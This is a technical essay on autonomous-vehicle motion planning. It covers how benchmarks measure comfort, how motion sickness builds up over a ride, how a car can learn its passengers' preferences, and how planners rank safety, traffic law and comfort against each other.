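A smooth ride can still be unpleasant. The survey *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a study that traced discomfort either to unwanted body movement, as in sharp braking, or to a perceived danger outside, such as following another car too closely. The study used ten rides in San Francisco with two participants, who rated their comfort from 1 to 10 during the ride, so it identifies causes of discomfort but doesn't give a usable threshold. *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* (Peng, Wei and Solernou, 2025) likewise describes driving style by both kinematic factors (how the vehicle moves) and proxemic factors (how close it comes to other things).

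An engineer can measure closeness as a gap in metres, as a headway (the gap divided by the car's speed) or as the time to collision if nobody changes speed or direction. Each of these must be compared with passengers' ratings before it can be used to measure comfort. The safe following distance from the previous section is not enough to measure comfort, because a passenger may be uneasy at a gap that the formula accepts. In the example of the parked van, squeezing past inside the lane at walking pace involves almost no acceleration, so a comfort rule based on motion alone would rate it very highly. A passenger watching the van's mirror go by the window might rate it lower because the van is so close.

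### The limits built into benchmarks

Researchers mostly compare planners on shared benchmarks, whose comfort limits have become a default definition of comfort. nuPlan (2023), a benchmark from the company Motional, applies seven limits, which its developers set by examining recordings of expert drivers.

| Quantity | nuPlan limit | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up | 2.40 m/s² | "Terrible" begins at 2.12 (de Winkel and colleagues) |
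| Braking | 4.05 m/s² | Uncomfortable above 2.0 (Elayan and Kontar) |
| Lateral acceleration | 4.89 m/s² | "Terrible" begins at 1.87 (de Winkel and colleagues) |
| Jerk along the car | 4.13 m/s³ | Jerky above 2.5 (Elayan and Kontar) |
| Total jerk | 8.37 m/s³ | |
| Yaw rate (how fast the car turns) | 0.95 rad/s, or 54° per second | |
| Yaw acceleration | 1.93 rad/s² | |

To pass the comfort test, a trajectory must stay within all seven limits throughout the scenario. NAVSIM, a later benchmark for end-to-end models, uses the same limits. *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) reports that human drivers passed 99.9% of the time. A baseline that drives straight ahead at constant speed passed 100% of the time, including on a set of difficult scenes where its overall score was 22.4 out of 100.

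These limits exclude extreme driving but do not measure comfort. They permit more than twice the lateral acceleration that participants in the simulator would have called terrible, and a car that braked at 4 m/s² for every traffic light would pass. The limits suit a test meant to catch planners that drive as no human would, but they cannot distinguish a pleasant ride from a barely tolerable one. Almost every reasonable planner passes, so the result gives developers little reason to improve comfort. Comfort also counts for only a sixth of the weighted part of NAVSIM's score.

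A newer version of the NAVSIM score has two comfort tests, described in *EPDMS Metrics*, part of the documentation for the open-source driving software Autoware. "History comfort" applies the nuPlan limits to the planned trajectory joined to the last 1.5 seconds of actual driving, so a plan that begins with a jolt fails. "Extended comfort" compares each plan with the one before it. Where the two overlap in time, their accelerations may differ by no more than 0.7 m/s² (root mean square), with similar limits for jerk and turning. This catches a planner whose plans keep changing, even though they may each look smooth. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026) notes that in nuPlan, later plans cause the car to depart from earlier ones, so a smooth plan does not guarantee a smooth ride.

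The nuPlan limits have caused a worse problem in another benchmark, Bench2Drive, which tests end-to-end models in a simulator on 220 routes, each built around a difficult situation. Bench2Drive splits each route into one-second segments, and its comfort score is the share of segments within the limits. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) re-ran eight models and found a correlation of 0.97 between the comfort score and the share of time a model spent standing still. A stationary car meets every limit, so each segment it spends standing still counts as comfortable. VAD, the model with the highest comfort score, was stationary 48% of the time and had the second-lowest driving score.

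Programming errors made this worse. The code used a rate of ten measurements per second when the simulator recorded twenty, which doubled the calculated jerk. It also compared turning rates in degrees with limits in radians, which made the rates about 57 times too large. As a result, almost any segment in which the car moved counted as uncomfortable. Correcting these errors reduced the correlation between measured comfort and standing still only to 0.66. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues then divided each route by distance instead of time, and the correlation fell to 0.06.

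Under the old score, better driving appeared to require a rougher ride. That relationship disappeared under the corrected score after controlling for speed, though faster models still tended to be less comfortable. Eight models are too few to rule out a weaker conflict between comfort and good driving. The corrected score keeps nuPlan's limits, so it measures how much of the road a model covers without extreme motion.

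*Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) leaves Bench2Drive's comfort score out of its main comparisons, even though its planners ranked second and fourth on it. The paper objects that the score rewards inaction and that the right response in many of the benchmark's scenarios is a hard brake or a sharp swerve, which counts as a failure under ordinary comfort limits.

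### Motion sickness

Motion sickness can build up during a ride, so a passenger who feels well after the first roundabout may feel ill after the twentieth, even if the car takes them all in the same way. The usual explanation is sensory conflict, a mismatch between the acceleration and tilt that the inner ear detects, the movement that the eyes see, and what the brain expects. For example, a passenger reading a phone sees a cabin that appears still while their inner ear detects every bend. Slow, repeated motion at roughly 0.1 to 0.5 cycles per second causes the most sickness, and it is typical of stop-and-go traffic and winding roads.

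Researchers commonly measure motion sickness with the Motion Illness Symptoms Classification (MISC), on which people rate their symptoms from 0 to 10. A rating of 0 means no symptoms, 1 means slight unease, 2 to 5 cover symptoms such as dizziness, sweating and headache, 6 to 9 cover increasing nausea, and 10 means vomiting.

Predicting this rating requires calculating the conflict at each moment and accumulating it over time. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines two existing models to do this. The first estimates the conflict between the vertical direction the body senses and the one it expects, based on the car's acceleration and rotation and whether the passenger is looking inside, looking outside or has their eyes closed. The second converts that conflict into a MISC rating that rises with continued exposure.

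A simplified accumulator shows why duration matters. Suppose that a steady level of conflict would eventually bring a passenger to sickness level *L*, and that the approach has a time constant *T* of ten minutes. After *t* minutes the level is

*S*(*t*) = *L*(1 − e^(−*t*/*T*)).

The passenger reaches 10% of *L* after one minute and 86% after twenty minutes. If the road then becomes perfectly smooth, 61% of the accumulated sickness remains five minutes later. The passenger's condition on a given gentle bend therefore depends on what came before it.

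A limit on momentary acceleration doesn't account for how motion sickness builds up over time. Suppose a car's acceleration in slow traffic swings between +0.5 and −0.5 m/s² and back every five seconds. Its peak acceleration falls in the "very good" band, and its peak jerk is about 0.63 m/s³, below even the 0.9 m/s³ limit. The car stays within both limits throughout the trip, yet half an hour of this is the kind of motion that makes susceptible people ill. If the acceleration limit were low enough to exclude such motion, the car could hardly turn or stop. A planner instead has to keep a running estimate of sickness and carry it over from one plan to the next, because a plan typically covers only the next several seconds.

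The estimate also has to fit the person. Mo and colleagues use three sets of values drawn from earlier measurements of individuals:

| Susceptibility | Strength of response | Time constant |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9.5 | 86 s |
| Medium | 10.8 | 27 s |
| High | 41.5 | 58 s |

The medium passenger responds about as strongly as the low one but much sooner, while the high one responds roughly four times as strongly. A single sickness limit based on an average passenger would make rides needlessly slow for some people and fail to protect those most prone to sickness. Mo and colleagues assume that the car already knows these values and where the passenger is looking, which would be hard for a taxi to know about a new passenger. Their method also learns how an individual passenger weighs speed against sickness. They tested it on simulated passengers in drives of at most a minute. It shows how a planner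 can account for sickness, but they did not test whether real passengers would feel better.

### When a comfort limit has to yield

A car that has to stop within a fixed distance may need to brake harder than a comfort limit allows. Braking steadily at *a* from speed *v* takes a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). From 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), ignoring reaction time, that is about 48 m at 2 m/s² and 24 m at 4 m/s².

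Suppose a traffic light changes when a car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) is 35 m from the stop line. To stop in time, the car has to brake at 13.9²/(2 × 35), or about 2.8 m/s². It can do this easily on a dry road, and a traffic code that requires drivers to stop when they safely can would require it here. But if the planner treats 2 m/s² as a hard limit on braking, the car would cross the line at about 26 km/h and stop 13 m beyond it, probably in the junction. A hard jerk limit can also prevent the lawful stop. At 0.9 m/s³, braking builds up so slowly that the car would cross the line at about 38 km/h, even with no limit on how hard it could eventually brake.

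Some necessary stops would still exceed a looser limit. nuPlan's limit of 4.05 m/s² would permit this stop, but if a child ran into the road 15 m ahead, the car would have to brake at 6.4 m/s².

In *Comfort by Construction*, Rothenhäusler, Jost and colleagues (2026) trained driving agents that could choose only actions within fixed comfort limits, and tested them in simulation on 10,000 recorded traffic scenes. With limits set at the extremes of human driving, their best method had a collision rate of 1.65%. With tighter limits based on what seated passengers find acceptable, the collision rate rose to 2.27%, and the share of vehicles reaching their goals fell from 96.9% to 92.7%.

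Without any envelope the collision rate was only 0.48%, but this makes the unrestricted agents look better than they were, because they avoided crashes with last-moment manoeuvres whose jerk reached about 46 times the limit. Rothenhäusler and colleagues defend hard limits because a penalty alone never rules out a violent manoeuvre, and they point out that a developer can choose a looser envelope. Their argument is good for training, where hard limits stop an agent from relying on motion no passenger would accept, but on the road a car about to hit someone should brake as hard as its tyres allow.

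The car must therefore be able to exceed comfort limits when necessary, as the European Commission's limit for standing occupants allows in an emergency, but the limits should still influence its behavior after it exceeds them. In the traffic-light example, braking at once requires a deceleration of 2.8 m/s², while waiting another 10 m raises that to 3.9 m/s². A violation score that grows with the excess, as in the earlier speeding example, gives the planner a reason to brake immediately.

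## Learning what a driver or passenger wants

A ride can stay within every comfort limit and still annoy its passenger. One person may want to overtake a lorry that another would rather follow. To act on such differences, a planner needs each occupant's preference weights, which are numbers that express how that person trades off speed, smoothness and similar goals. Few people could state these numbers, so engineers have to infer them.

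| Method | Cost to the occupant | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Preset mode | One tap | Too coarse, and the manufacturer decides what each mode means |
| Copying the person's driving | Ten minutes to several hours, and a driving licence | People may not want a car that drives as they do |
| Choosing between pairs of trips | Dozens of questions | Answers are noisy, and different weights can explain them equally well |
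| Spoken instruction | One sentence | "Hurry up" does not say by how much |
| Bodily and emotional signals | No effort, but constant monitoring | A signal shows a feeling without its cause |

### Preset modes and style labels

Tesla's driving software has offered "Chill", "Average" and "Assertive" modes, as Bao and Li (2025) note in *Your Ride, Your Rules*. Modes are easy to use, and engineers can test each one in advance. But they put all driving on a single scale, so someone who likes to pull away briskly but wants a long gap behind lorries has no suitable mode.

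Research datasets often use the same kind of scale. *StyleDrive* (Hao, Jing and colleagues, at the AI conference AAAI-26) labelled nearly 30,000 real driving scenes from Singapore and the United States as aggressive, normal or conservative, without asking the drivers what they liked. Each scene got one label from rules about speed, gaps and similar measurements, and another from a vision-language model given the video. A scene counted as aggressive if either method labelled it that way, and as conservative only if both did. About 80% of scenes were labelled normal, 15% aggressive and 5% conservative.

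Hao and colleagues then gave the labels to four end-to-end driving models as an extra input. They scored the results out of 100 for safety, progress and comfort, with some thresholds adjusted to the labelled style. Three models improved, and the best rose from 79.3 to 84.1. They take this as evidence that the labels are valid. But the best model still scored 83.9 when they labelled every scene conservative, which was wrong for about 95% of them. This weakens their conclusion, because either little of the gain came from matching the driver's style or a mismatch barely affects the score.

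StyleDrive's labels also describe scenes, not individual drivers. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Like Yourself*, point out that StyleDrive does not identify its drivers, so nobody can use it to learn what one person does consistently. *STAGE* (2026) replaces the three coarse labels with continuous values learned from comparisons between pairs of driving recordings.

### Copying the person's own driving

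Dong and colleagues built a dataset that identifies its drivers. Fifty people each drove four one-kilometre routes in a simulator, two routes eight times each and the other two twice each, which took 55 hours in total. The repetition is necessary because one cannot tell from a single drive whether a behaviour is habit or chance.

A system that has already learned from other drivers needs less data from a new one. In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on the driving of 30 people, who each spent ten minutes in a motion simulator. The network summarises a person's style in three numbers and uses them to set the car's speed, following distance and lane changes. For 24 new people, it matched their average speed with 94% accuracy and their time gap to the car ahead with 80%. The researchers could also make the car more or less aggressive than the person while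 leaving other habits mostly unchanged.

In *Driving Style Alignment for LLM-powered Driver Agent*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) investigated why drivers act as they do. They had 24 people drive 5.7 km through a city, then interviewed each for up to two hours, using video of the drive to go through every decision. Some drivers claimed a style that their driving data didn't show. Only three were clearly fast and two clearly slow.

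Yang and colleagues gave driving agents built on GPT-4 examples of either risky or cautious decisions, then tested them in simulated traffic with deliberately erratic road users. With their full method, the risky agent had about 4.8 collisions per kilometre and the cautious one 0.7. An agent that copies a driver can therefore also copy the driver's risk-taking.

### Do people want a car that drives like them?

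Basu, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* Fifteen students drove a simulated route. On a later day, they rode parts of it as passengers while the car drove itself in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers did not tell them that one style was theirs, and had smoothed the recordings to make them harder to recognise.

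Overall, the participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own, but they thought they were choosing their own. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs. The style they preferred had a correlation of 0.86 with the style they believed was theirs, which had a correlation of only 0.40 with their actual style. Someone who asks for a car that "drives like me" may therefore want one that drives more defensively than they do in the recordings.

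The difference was significant on two of the four tasks. On another task, several participants preferred the defensive car although they had left more room than it did in their own driving, and one complained that their own recorded driving left too much space. The study was small, the simulator did not move, and participants could choose only among four styles.

Later studies mostly agree that people want some extra caution, but they find many exceptions. Schrum and colleagues had 24 participants ride with a close copy of their own driving style, a more cautious version and a more aggressive one. More than 25% preferred the cautious version and more than 20% preferred the aggressive one. Conscientious people tended to favour caution, while people who described themselves as fast drivers rated the aggressive version above the close copy.

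Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, had 24 people ride in a moving simulator that replayed the driving of one defensive and one aggressive human driver. The riders found the defensive style more comfortable, especially on difficult roads. The researchers defined a "natural" style as the one closest to the rider's own driving, and people who scored high on sensation seeking found the aggressive style more natural.

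Trust may explain part of the variation. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, asked 103 people how fast they would drive in various written scenarios and how fast they would want an automated car to go. On average they wanted the car to go about 3 km/h slower. The fitted relationship, with trust rated from 1 to 5, was

difference in km/h = −9.83 + 2.01 × trust.

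People with the least trust wanted the car to drive almost 8 km/h slower than they would, and those with the most trust wanted it to drive at nearly their own speed. Trust explained only about 15% of the variation, and nobody in the study rode in a car. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports a similar pattern from a survey. Most respondents wanted a car that drove less aggressively than they do, while those who trusted the technology expected it to drive as they do.

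Driving style may also matter less than other features of a system. In *The effect of varying levels of vehicle automation on drivers' lane changing behaviour*, drivers preferred the more automated of two systems even though its lane changes were quite different from their own, apparently because it did not require them to intervene.

A car could reasonably start by driving slightly more cautiously than its occupant does, then adjust to feedback. That feedback has to come from something other than the occupant's own driving, because people cannot easily demonstrate a style they like but do not use.

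### Choosing between pairs of trips

People can more easily say which of two trips was better than put a number on either. A standard model turns such choices into preference weights *w*. It describes each trip by a list of features *r*, where higher numbers are better, and assumes that the trip's value to the person is *w*·*r*, the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. It adds a random amount to each trip's value to account for inattention and anything the features omit, and assumes the person picks the trip with the higher total.

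If the random amounts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a usual assumption in models of choice, their difference follows a logistic curve. The probability of choosing trip A over trip B is then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[*w*·*r*(A) − *w*·*r*(B)])).

Multiplying the top and bottom by exp(*w*·*r*(A)) gives the usual form:

P(A) = exp(*w*·*r*(A)) / (exp(*w*·*r*(A)) + exp(*w*·*r*(B))).

Two trips of equal value each have a 50% chance, and the odds become more lopsided as the values move apart.

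Suppose the features are slowness, sickness and acceleration, each given a negative score. Trip A is fast but rough, with *r*(A) = (−1, −3, −2). Trip B is slow but gentle, with *r*(B) = (−3, −1, −1). Someone who weights all three features equally values A at −2 and B at −1.67, so they choose A with probability 1 / (1 + e^0.33), or about 42%.

The software learns the weights by starting with several candidate sets of weights and updating the probability of each using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each set's probability by the probability that a person with those weights would have given the observed answer. In this example, the software starts with three equally likely sets, and the passenger chooses A.

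| Candidate | Weights (speed, sickness, acceleration) | Chance of choosing A | Belief after one "A" | Belief after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 79% | 57% | 75% |
| Balanced | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 42% | 30% | 21% |
| Queasy | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 18% | 13% | 4% |

After one answer, the average speed weight rises from 0.41 to 0.57, and the average sickness weight falls from 0.41 to 0.26. If the passenger then chooses B from a similar pair, the probabilities of the three candidates become 30%, 43% and 27%, making the balanced candidate the most likely. The method can therefore still update its estimate when answers contradict each other. Real systems use the same method with thousands of possible weightings.

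The main drawback is that people must answer many questions. In *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018), ten people each answered 150 questions about simulated driving. About 70 were enough to produce sensible driving in a simple scenario where the software controlled only the steering, at a fixed speed. The follow-up, *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (2024), found that random questions work poorly because many are redundant. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (2023) reduces the number by asking during the drive, when the answer affects what the car should do next, such as whether to slow down behind a car or overtake it.

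### A controller that adapts to its passenger

Mo and colleagues built the pairwise model into a complete controller, together with the motion-sickness model described earlier. Every quarter of a second, the controller plans ten seconds ahead and minimises

0.5 × (*w*ᵥ*J*ᵥ + *w*ₘ*J*ₘ + *w*ₐ*J*ₐ) + 0.5 × *J*ₛ.

The first three costs are for driving slowly, predicted sickness and acceleration. Their weights start equal, always add up to one and adapt to the passenger. The last cost, *J*ₛ, grows when a predicted collision is less than five seconds away. Its weight is fixed, so learning cannot reduce it directly, but learning can make another cost count for more relative to it. When a passenger's speed weight rises from a third to nearly one, speed counts almost three times as much relative to the collision cost.

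Mo and colleagues tested the controller on three simulated passengers, each defined by a formula for their emotions:

- Alice cares only about speed.
- Bob likes speed but loses points steadily for acceleration and sickness.
- Zoey likes speed until her sickness reaches 1 on the ten-point scale, the level of slight unease, at which point her score drops below −1,000.

The researchers tested each passenger at low, medium and high susceptibility to sickness, making nine cases. In each case, the passenger took 256 drives of up to a minute on a simulated three-lane highway. After every eight drives, the software compared pairs of drives, treated the one with the higher average emotion score as preferred, and updated the weights. The researchers compared the initial and final weights on four separate test drives per case.

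| Passenger and susceptibility | Final weights (speed, sickness, acceleration) | Emotion score, initial → final |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, low | 0.87, 0.10, 0.04 | 17.34 → 18.82 |
| Alice, medium | 0.98, 0.00, 0.01 | 19.82 → 20.07 |
| Alice, high | 0.97, 0.00, 0.02 | 17.94 → 19.84 |
| Bob, low | 0.14, 0.81, 0.06 | 15.43 → 15.49 |
| Bob, medium | 0.20, 0.65, 0.15 | 15.85 → 15.10 |
| Bob, high | 0.55, 0.03, 0.42 | 13.78 → 14.09 |
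| Zoey, low | 0.87, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.69 → 0.76 |
| Zoey, medium | 0.82, 0.09, 0.09 | 0.75 → 0.76 |
| Zoey, high | 0.61, 0.06, 0.33 | 0.75 → −33.25 |

Average emotion scores improved in seven of the nine cases, but each average comes from only four test drives. For Alice at both low and medium susceptibility, the score improved on only one of the four drives, but by enough to raise the average. For Bob at medium susceptibility, it improved on three drives but fell on the fourth by enough to lower the average.

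The weights are also hard to interpret. Bob's sickness weight is close to zero when he is most prone to sickness, probably because the acceleration weight accounts for some of the same effect. Mo and colleagues repeated the experiment with only two of the three weights, dropping either sickness or acceleration. One or the other of these simpler versions had the best emotion score in eight of the nine cases.

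A separate module, the safety supervisor, checked the next 1.5 seconds of each planned trajectory for collisions and road edges, and replaced the trajectory if it failed. It intervened in 1.621% of learning frames, or about one second per minute of driving. With the final weights, it intervened most often for Alice at high susceptibility, in 4.3% of frames.

There were no collisions in drives with the full method, but 49 times the supervisor found no safe option and chose the command that delayed the predicted violation longest. The car also exceeded its motion limits 106 times, mostly when the planner failed to find a solution and used a simple fallback. Lateral acceleration once reached 11.7 m/s², against a limit of 2.2 m/s², so the fallback and the supervisor need to stay within the same limits as the planner.

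Zoey's failure at high susceptibility has a more basic cause. The controller treats sickness as a soft cost, so a large enough gain in speed can outweigh the penalty for crossing the threshold. With her final weights, each planning step above the threshold adds about 0.045 to the passenger cost, while driving at 22 m/s instead of 19 lowers it by about 0.026 per step. If we ignore the cost of accelerating, a plan could spend half its time above the threshold and still have a lower passenger cost than a slower plan. In one of her four test drives, her sickness rose to 1.08 and stayed above the threshold for nearly eight seconds, which gave that drive an average score of −135.

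Learning from Zoey's answers made this worse. With the initial weights, the penalty for crossing the sickness threshold was about 0.25 per step, and no test drive crossed it. Pairwise answers show which drive she preferred but not by how much, so a very bad drive counts no more than a slightly slow one. A larger sickness weight would make crossings rarer but would also slow the car when she was not at risk of feeling ill. A limit on predicted sickness would represent her preference more directly, but would only be as reliable as the prediction.

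Simulated passengers can reveal this kind of flaw, but they cannot show that the method would work on people. Their emotions came from exact formulas based on the car's motion and the sickness it caused, whereas a real passenger's expression may also change for unrelated reasons, such as a phone call. A real person would also need more than four hours to complete 256 one-minute drives, and their preferences would probably shift during that time.

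### Spoken instructions and bodily signals

Passengers can give spoken instructions quickly, even if they have no driving licence. The system in *From Words to Wheels* (2024) turned commands such as "I'm going to be late for the train" into driving styles. Ten volunteers judged 1,000 driving events, and in 72% of them they found that the system matched the command better than a standard car-following model did. The standard model was fairly easy to beat, because it is a general-purpose formula that does not interpret commands.

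The difficulty is turning instructions into numbers. *Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to translate an instruction and a scene description into a preferred speed, comfort thresholds, and weights for safety, efficiency and comfort. These values then guide the driving model's training. Unlike Mo and colleagues' method, this one lets the instruction change the safety weight and the shortest acceptable time to collision. Misinterpreting "I'm in a rush" could therefore reduce the safety margin as well as the journey time.

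Bodily signals can be measured without any effort from the passenger. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, tested several kinds with 144 participants in automated vehicles in real traffic. Breathing, camera and voice measurements proved reliable and practical for inferring how passengers felt. But detecting anxiety isn't enough to decide how the car should respond, because a passenger anxious about its speed wants it to slow down, while one anxious about missing a flight may want it to speed up.

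Bao and Li's system estimates a passenger's emotions from brain signals, heart rate, facial expressions and speech, then slows down for anxious passengers and speeds up for impatient ones. They tested it in simulation with recordings from an existing emotion dataset, relabelling anger as impatience. Approaching a red light on a road with a 60 km/h limit, the car averaged 59.6 km/h for a very impatient passenger and 26.3 km/h for a very anxious one. For the impatient passenger, it then braked at 5.5 m/s², far harder than most people find comfortable.

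The passenger's mood also affected people outside the car. The car stopped about 1.7 m from a pedestrian when the passenger was very impatient and 6 m away when the passenger was very anxious. This is one reason to limit what an occupant may choose.

### Wishes that change during a trip

Bao and Li give the example of a commuter who feels rushed at first but relaxes after realising they will arrive in time. Mo and colleagues assume that preferences stay constant, so their method would fit one set of weights to the commuter's early and late answers, producing a compromise between the commuter's earlier and later preferences. They suggest modelling the change or giving older answers less influence. Giving older answers less influence lets the car adapt faster, but it also makes one careless answer matter more.

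*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) models changing preferences by assuming that a person switches between modes, each with its own weights. It learns both the weights and the pattern of switching from pairwise choices. The method worked with simulated users, even when their answers were noisy. Wang and colleagues instead separate lasting habits from current wishes. Their model learns habits from a driver's profile and past driving, using data from 30 people in 20 simulated scenarios. It treats each instruction as a temporary adjustment, so a request to hurry on one trip does not make later trips faster.

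Within a single drive, Bao and Li switched the simulated passenger from impatient to anxious, back to impatient and then to relaxed, and the car adjusted its speed each time. They switched the signals to relaxed themselves once the car's speed suited the simulated passenger, so the test shows that the car responds to signals but not that its response calms passengers.

### Several occupants and second thoughts

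These methods generally learn from one person at a time. When several people share a car, the choice of method partly determines whose preferences the car follows. A preset mode may reflect the wishes of the person who booked the trip, who might not be aboard, while a voice system favours whoever speaks up.

Averaging the occupants' weights can hide a disagreement. If the hurried passenger and the queasy passenger from the earlier example share a car, their average weights are 0.45 for speed, 0.45 for sickness and 0.1 for acceleration. Someone with those weights would choose the fast trip 48% of the time, which is close to indifference, even though the two passengers strongly prefer different trips. Averaging also lets passengers pull the result toward what they want by exaggerating their preferences.

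The car could instead try to protect whoever would be worst off. It would then need to compare how dissatisfied different people are, but pairwise choices show only each person's own trade-offs. Sickness is easier to compare because the rating scale describes symptoms. A car could reasonably slow down for a passenger close to nausea even if the other three want to go faster.

A single passenger can also want something they would reject on reflection. Someone who asks the car to hurry may not realise that driving 5 km at 60 km/h instead of 50 saves only one minute. A passenger prone to motion sickness may enjoy a fast start and regret it twenty minutes later. The car can show the likely time saved before it speeds up, and ask for a rating after the trip as well as during it. Mo and colleagues use emotion readings partly so that passengers do not have to remember and compare whole trips, but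 the readings stop when the drive ends, so they do not capture later regret.

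## Combining the objectives and keeping the layers consistent

A planner must choose one trajectory, so it needs a single ranking of the candidates that accounts for collisions, traffic law, comfort and the occupant's preferences. Engineers mostly build this ranking with a weighted sum, hard limits, a lexicographic order or a rulebook. Regulators and safety engineers set the highest-priority rules, the manufacturer adds comfort rules, and the occupant adds preferences last, often long after the car has left the factory. No layer may override the ones above it.

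### Weighted sums

Suppose a traffic light changes as a car approaches. In trajectory A, the car brakes hard and stops, with a law cost of 0 and a discomfort of 6. In trajectory B, it continues through the light, with a law cost of 1 and a discomfort of 1. The engineer has set the law weight to 10.

| Comfort weight | Total for A | Total for B | Planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 11 | A |
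| 3 | 18 | 13 | B |

The choice switches from A to B at a comfort weight of 2. This can happen without anyone deciding that the car may run red lights. The comfort weight may have risen only because the software learned that its passenger dislikes hard braking, while the law weight stayed the same. Fixing the weight of the higher objective, as Mo and colleagues do for collision risk, does not prevent this. Capping the comfort weight below 2 would keep A ahead of B here, but the choice would switch at a lower weight for another pair of trajectories with a smaller violation or a harsher stop.

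Whether a penalty is large enough also depends on the rewards it is weighed against. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) works out the totals for a reward that gives a car up to one point for every tenth of a second at the desired speed and takes away one point for a collision. A car that completes a 1 km route at 30 km/h earns 1,200 points. One that crashes halfway earns 599, and one that never moves earns 25. The collision penalty would have to exceed 575 points for standing still to score better than a drive that is certain to crash halfway.

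Weighted sums can also miss good compromises. Suppose three trajectories have these scores for delay and discomfort, where lower is better: fast (0, 10), moderate (6, 6) and slow (10, 0). With equal weights of a half, the totals are 5, 6 and 5. Any other weights that add up to one bring either the fast or the slow trajectory below 5 and leave the moderate one at 6, so the moderate one never wins. A passenger who wants that compromise cannot get it, however well the software has learned their weights. Razzaq, Theurkauf and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality*, discuss a weighted maximum as the usual alternative. It rates each trajectory by its largest weighted score, which here gives 5, 3 and 5, so the moderate trajectory wins. They add that it is hard to predict which weights will produce which compromise.

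An obvious fix is to make the law weight very large. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) at TORC Robotics, a subsidiary of Daimler Truck, took this approach in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*. Their experimental controller has four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) with weights that differ by orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that this only biases the controller toward the right priorities, because a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one.

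Hajieghrary and colleagues' controller squares each violation before weighting it, so small violations add almost no penalty. Suppose that each extra m/s over the speed limit reduces the other penalties by *g*, and that an excess of *s* carries a penalty of *ρs*². The net gain, *gs* − *ρs*², is greatest at *s* = *g*/2*ρ*, which is above zero however large *ρ* is. With a linear penalty of *ρs*, the net gain is (*g* − *ρ*)*s*, so the best excess is zero once *ρ* exceeds *g*. They chose squares because the solver handled them better, and they accept that even the safety tier settled just below full compliance as a result.

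Despite these problems, weighted scores remain the norm. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) note in *ScenicRules* that the nuPlan, NAVSIM and CommonRoad benchmarks all combine their objectives this way, with no explicit priorities.

### Hard limits

A hard limit prevents a planner from trading legality for comfort, however heavily comfort is weighted. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a planner that looks up the traffic rules for the current scene and removes every manoeuvre they forbid. In a no-passing zone, for instance, it disables lane changes for overtaking.

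Limits cause trouble when they conflict. In the example of the parked van, an engineer might want three limits: do not cross the solid line, keep a normal gap, and do not stay blocked. Waiting behind the van breaks the limit on staying blocked, squeezing past inside the lane breaks the gap limit, and both routes over the line break the line limit. The planner has then deleted every trajectory and has no basis for choosing which limit to relax. If the engineer drops the limit on staying blocked, the car can only wait, possibly for twenty minutes.

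Better engineering would not remove such conflicts entirely. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz et al., 2026) lists three causes: other road users break the rules, the specification is too strict, or one of its assumptions proves wrong. Engineers could write an exception for each conflict in advance, such as letting a car enter a bike lane to avoid a crash, but Halder and colleagues consider this cumbersome and often intractable. Even 15 rules form more than 32,000 combinations of two or more rules.

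Hard constraints are better suited to physical limits. In TORC's controller, only the bounds on acceleration, steering and speed are hard. Even collision avoidance is a soft constraint, with the largest weight, so that the controller can still produce a plan when an impact is unavoidable.

### Lexicographic order

In a lexicographic order, a lower objective counts only when all higher ones are tied. Dictionaries order words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match. With law ranked above comfort, A beats B because its law cost is lower, regardless of how uncomfortable either is, so changing the comfort weight cannot change the result.

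This order looks like a weighted sum with an infinitely large law weight, but a finite weight is enough when costs are whole numbers. If no cost can exceed 6, a law weight of 7 and a comfort weight of 1 always reproduce the order, because one unit of law cost outweighs the greatest possible discomfort. With these weights, A scores 6 and B scores 8. Razzaq and colleagues generalize this to any number of objectives by setting each weight to the next lower weight multiplied by one more than the largest possible cost.

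Most driving costs are not whole numbers. If B had a law cost of 0.001, the law weight would have to exceed 5,000 to keep A ranked ahead of B, and at 0.0001 it would have to exceed 50,000. *Lexicographic Descent* (Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues) shows that a large enough weight ranks any two given trajectories correctly, but that in general no finite weight works for every pair.

No other formula can solve this either, because no function can turn two or more continuous costs into a single number that always matches the lexicographic order. Razzaq and colleagues prove this result, which goes back to Gérard Debreu in 1954. If such a function existed, then at each law cost it would have to give different numbers to a trajectory with discomfort 0 and one with discomfort 1, leaving a gap between them. Gaps for different law costs could not overlap, because every trajectory with the lower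 law cost has to rank ahead of every trajectory with the higher one. Each gap would contain at least one fraction, so every possible law cost would have a fraction of its own. This is impossible because there are more real numbers than fractions.

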